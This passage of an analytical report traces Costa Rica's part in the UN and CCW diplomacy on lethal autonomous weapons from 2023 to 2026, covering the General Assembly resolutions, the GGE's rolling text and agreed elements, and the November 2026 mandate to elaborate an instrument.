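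States did not vote separately on the paragraph stressing the human role in the use of force, or on the one ruling out the use of any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They were arguing about what to do next, much as they do in Geneva.

### 2026: "advance to negotiations"

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved draft L.37, in which the Assembly asks CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. The request is much more direct than the previous year's, under which states were to complete the elements first and negotiate at some later point. But the draft kept the word "instrument" and the same forum.

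Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the fourth draft received 163 votes in favour, and named the five states that voted against it. His article does not list the sponsors, and Costa Rica's sponsorship is unconfirmed. During the committee's debates that month, Norway wanted a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations, and Egypt wanted a fixed time limit for the talks.

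The sponsors had less than three weeks to use the result before the CCW's review conference met in Geneva. The conference agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The full Assembly votes on the committee's drafts some weeks after the committee does. It had begun voting by 4 December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese text on the peaceful uses of technology. Whether the Assembly had also voted on L.37 by then is unconfirmed. With 163 votes in committee, the draft was very unlikely to fail.

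### Does New York weaken Geneva?

Russia has objected to the Assembly's work since the first vote. In November 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that the draft was "aimed at undermining the activities" of the GGE, according to the official record of the UN General Assembly. Russia voted against the resolution and against four of its paragraphs.

There are serious arguments against a second forum. It takes up the time of small delegations, including Costa Rica's, and lets governments repeat their positions instead of narrowing their differences. If treaty supporters believe they can move to New York whenever they like, they have less reason to compromise in Geneva, and the states with the most advanced weapons might then stop expecting the Geneva talks to produce rules. Klare and Liang describe a similar division in the replies to the Secretary-General, between governments that wanted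 to discuss the issue only within the CCW and governments willing to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

The sponsors answer that the Assembly supports the CCW. At the May 2025 consultations, Austria (2025) called the discussion "an important bridge" between New York and Geneva, and suggested that states outside the convention could join it or attend as observers. The 2025 resolution also encourages more states to join it. Brazil, a sponsor since 2024, told the GGE more bluntly in August 2024 that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay and that states should consider every option.

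So far the record supports the sponsors. On 17 November 2023, just over two weeks after the first committee vote, CCW members agreed that the GGE should "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The vote did not prevent that decision, though it may not have caused it. The resolutions of 2025 and 2026 then sent the main task back to Geneva. Russia and the United States opposed the 2026 text, but their opposition is hard to explain as a defence of the CCW because the text asked the CCW itself to negotiate. Løvold's simpler explanation is that both countries prefer open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

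Russia's suspicion has some basis. In its May 2025 statement, Stop Killer Robots welcomed efforts to move the issue beyond Geneva and into the wider arena "where it belongs". Costa Rica also leaves open the option of negotiating outside the CCW, since its 2024 reply did not tie the negotiations to that convention. To take that option, the sponsors would have to propose a resolution that opens negotiations under the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear ban did in 2016. None of the first three resolutions did that, and the 2026 draft again sends the negotiations to the CCW. The large majorities for these texts do not mean that as many governments would vote for talks that the military powers might boycott.

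## The consensus talks in Geneva

Israel, Russia and the United States, which voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, are parties to the CCW, and each can block a decision in Geneva. The GGE met from 6 to 10 March 2023, less than two weeks after the Belén conference. At the GGE, Israel argued that humanitarian law does not require human control over weapons, because it does not prescribe how states should comply with its rules. Russia would accept a ban only on weapons that could never be used lawfully. It added that armies already operate many highly autonomous weapons, which left almost nothing to ban. Chile and Mexico replied that by this reasoning nobody would need the CCW either.

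*Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023), written for Reaching Critical Will, describes these exchanges and cites the Belén conference as an example of what was possible. It quotes Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru on the dangers of the weapons, but not Costa Rica.

### How the 2023 talks ended

The GGE's second session ended in May with a report that did little more than say that states must comply with humanitarian law. It suggested that states could limit the types of target a weapon engages, but did not require them to. If a government's own review found a weapon illegal, the report encouraged the government to share good practice but did not oblige it to give up the weapon. The GGE left the decision on its next mandate to the CCW's annual meeting in November.

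In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson (2023) concluded that treaty supporters should negotiate outside the CCW. Acheson predicted that the new mandate would provide ten days of meetings a year, because Russia would refuse more, and would otherwise differ little from the old one. The mandate did provide ten days, but its content improved more than Acheson predicted.

At the start of the November meeting, Russia objected to letting observers, including the ICRC and non-governmental organisations, speak in formal sessions. Costa Rica was one of at least 22 delegations that defended the usual practice. Russia did not give way, so the parties held the whole meeting informally and discussed the mandate behind closed doors, according to Varella and Acheson's *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). Russia was still raising the issue in September 2026, when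 it accepted non-governmental organisations at a preparatory meeting on condition that they made no accusations against states, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) shows.

At the same November meeting, Costa Rica spoke for the European, Latin American and Caribbean CCW members among the 36 signatories of the Belén and Ibero-American communiqués. (The figure fits the region's 33 states plus Andorra, Portugal and Spain.) It called for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and described a CCW protocol as one way to get it. This is the clearest case of Costa Rica leading in Geneva. It had turned the result of its own conference into a joint position inside the CCW, where the signatories could speak together even though they could not outvote Russia.

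The parties gave the GGE a mandate to formulate the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group was to report to the review conference in 2026 and, if possible, finish its work by the end of 2025. Varella and Acheson thought the wording gave only "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". Norway was later more hopeful, arguing that states would not draft the elements of an instrument unless an instrument was to follow. The text allowed both readings because an instrument does not have to be a treaty.

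### The rolling text

At the GGE's second session of 2024, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft that combined governments' proposals. It was called the "rolling text" because he revised it as the talks went on. Its sections, called boxes, covered the definition of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human control and precautions during a weapon's development and use. Like Draft Protocol VI, it had one tier of prohibitions and one of regulations.

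By September 2025 many governments thought the text was ready to negotiate. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 states (39 parties and three observers) declared themselves "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Costa Rica was one of them, but Brazil led the group and delivered the statement.

The membership was unlike that of the Belén conference and included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that the United Kingdom was not among them. The statement was also more cautious than Costa Rica's own position. In it, the states asked for "an instrument", without specifying that it be legally binding, and mentioned no forum except the CCW. Costa Rica evidently accepted weaker wording in return for wider support.

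Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) repeated the position on behalf of 44 states in a working paper for the parties' November meeting. Costa Rica was again one of the 44 but not one of the five that submitted the paper. The parties left no time to discuss it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

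Support grew in 2026, largely because the African members of the CCW endorsed the text as a group. By September, 76 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of it, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. These figures are from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team. The total includes all the states that joined the 2025 texts, among them Costa Rica.

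The same monitors recorded 26 countries making five or more statements at the March 2026 session, including Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama but not Costa Rica. The number of statements is a crude measure of influence, since Russia made the most. But a delegation that wants to change a draft has to argue over its wording, and Costa Rica's neighbours did more of that than Costa Rica did.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

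Early on Saturday 5 September 2026, the GGE adopted its report by consensus. For the first time, states that want a treaty and states that oppose one agreed on how to describe lethal autonomous weapons. Three days later, In den Bosch summarised the other elements, according to a United Nations transcript. States affirmed that humanitarian law applies and that using the weapons lawfully requires control and human judgement. They also listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

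The elements are not binding. The GGE recommended that the review conference endorse them, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Earlier in the process, Human Rights Watch had complained that the chair had removed a requirement for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Ireland said that the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 included predictability, reliability and traceability. The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records that Mexico was still welcoming language on predictability and traceability on 2 September. To reach agreement, the GGE left all of these terms out of the text it adopted three days later.

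The final text also lost references to ethics and to legal reviews of modified weapons. Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute. Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when modified systems need review and how existing law applies to their use. That may be partly true, but the GGE had spent 30 days in formal meetings since 2024, and the missing passages were already in draft.

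### How the agreed text differs from Draft Protocol VI

The two texts' definitions cover much the same technology, but the GGE kept the word "lethal", which Costa Rica had wanted to delete. The chair also issued an interpretive declaration about the definition. Colombia wanted future work to rely on the declaration as well as the report, which suggests the agreed wording alone left room for dispute.

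The two texts differ more on human control. Draft Protocol VI requires operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and switch it off, and the lack of such control is part of its test for a ban. The GGE's elements call for "control and human judgment" as a means of complying with the law, which Italy said people may exercise "directly or indirectly" under the text. Van Rooijen told the news agency AFP that the report affirmed *meaningful* human control, according to Ensegundos.do's *Casi 130 países acuerdan cómo definir las armas autónomas* (2026). That was probably a paraphrase, because Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect its call for meaningful control throughout a weapon's life cycle.

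If nobody can recall a loitering munition after launch, a government could still argue that its commander controlled it indirectly by choosing the area and the target profile beforehand. That would not be enough under Draft Protocol VI, which requires states to be able to deactivate the weapon.

Neither text bans autonomous weapons that target people. After the September agreement, the ICRC called this ban and a ban on unpredictable weapons outstanding issues that it wanted states to settle in negotiations. Costa Rica and its partners had left the ban on targeting people out of their 2022 draft, so the GGE did not weaken the draft on that point.

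Costa Rica lost more on traceability and predictability, which it had stressed in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General. It did better on bias. Norway noted that the agreed text highlights the need to reduce bias, although Mexico had wanted firmer provisions.

### The review conference of November 2026

Treaty supporters now wanted a mandate to negotiate, and seven states proposed one in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Costa Rica was not in the group, although it had worked with most of the seven on the first General Assembly resolution. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, credits that resolution to a cross-regional group that included Costa Rica. Its absence from the October proposal does not show that it disagreed with the plan, but other states had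 taken over the lead in Geneva.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. Løvold reported that Schialer's draft mandate provided for 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a "draft protocol" at the end. The extra year was a concession, but the draft kept the words "negotiate" and "protocol", which mattered most to treaty supporters.

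Russia had already set out its objections at the preparatory meeting in September. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". It also held that each state should decide how people control the weapons. The United States was less categorical. It wanted a mandate lasting several years, more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. Its delegate even described what work would be needed "to develop an instrument". But such a programme could also occupy experts for years without producing a treaty.

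The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its planned end into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland. He told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

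The GGE has until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down", and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that diplomats had failed to agree to negotiate a binding ban. The mandate still goes further than the 2023 one, which allowed the GGE to write only the elements of an instrument.

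The change of noun may matter more than the change of verb, since governments can elaborate a treaty as well as negotiate one. A "protocol" to the CCW would be a treaty, but an "instrument" could turn out to be the voluntary guidelines that Russia and the United States prefer. Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That follows the two-tier design Costa Rica supports, though a non-binding document could also have two tiers.

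### Costa Rica in 2026

Midway through the conference, observers counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, according to ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). The same number appears in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Costa Rica is probably among them, given its record, but this has not been confirmed, nor has what its delegation said at the conference. At the preparatory meeting of 8 September, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, Panama and Peru spoke about autonomous weapons, but Costa Rica did not.

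A new government took office in San José in May 2026. Whether it changed the country's policy on autonomous weapons is unconfirmed. By 27 August Maritza Chan, the former ambassador in New York who had chaired the First Committee, was head of disarmament at the foreign ministry. She spoke in that role at an Arms Trade Treaty meeting in Geneva (Chan Valverde, 2026, *Item 10 Five-Year Strategy for the Arms Trade Treaty*). Her appointment, which may predate the new government, kept her expertise within the ministry, but it also illustrates Zamora Zumbado's warning that Costa Rica's disarmament work can depend on a few individuals.

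### The dispute over consensus

Singapore argued for consensus on practical grounds in September 2026. Its delegate said that many governments regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a treaty without the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against leaving the CCW, because competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

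The September agreement strengthens the case for the consensus talks. The United States, Russia, India and Israel accepted a common description of the weapons and a statement that their lawful use requires human judgement. A conference of treaty supporters could have written a stronger text, but without the support of those four governments.

Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty because its members lacked a common purpose, decided by consensus, set no deadlines and threatened the participation of outsiders. The 2026 mandate partly addresses the lack of deadlines by limiting the work to two years. The other problems remain. The parties could agree on a mandate only by leaving open whether they want a treaty, and Russia still disputes what observers may say. Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat, adds that many countries that the weapons could affect are not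 in the CCW.

Consensus also favours governments that are content with the present law, which helps explain why so much could be cut from the text in its last days. Sri Lanka told the preparatory committee that consensus "should not be an obstacle to achieve progress", but did not propose replacing it.

Acheson replies to Singapore that most disarmament treaties began with willing governments, and that their rules also influenced how others developed and used weapons. This could happen again, but it would be harder with autonomous weapons than with cluster munitions. Anyone can photograph unexploded bomblets on the ground, but a drone's autonomy is in its software, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a person chose the target. That would make it difficult to shame an army that uses such drones.

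Article 8 of the CCW offers a possible route between the two forums. A state or group of states can propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, a negotiating conference must follow, and states outside the convention can take part, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. A single objection could not stop such a conference from meeting, but that does not settle how it would adopt a treaty.

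The 70 parties that wanted to negotiate on the GGE's text would be enough to convene negotiations if they all agreed to proceed over the military powers' objections, but some might not. France, one of the 70, told the preparatory committee that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards one "that could enjoy consensus".
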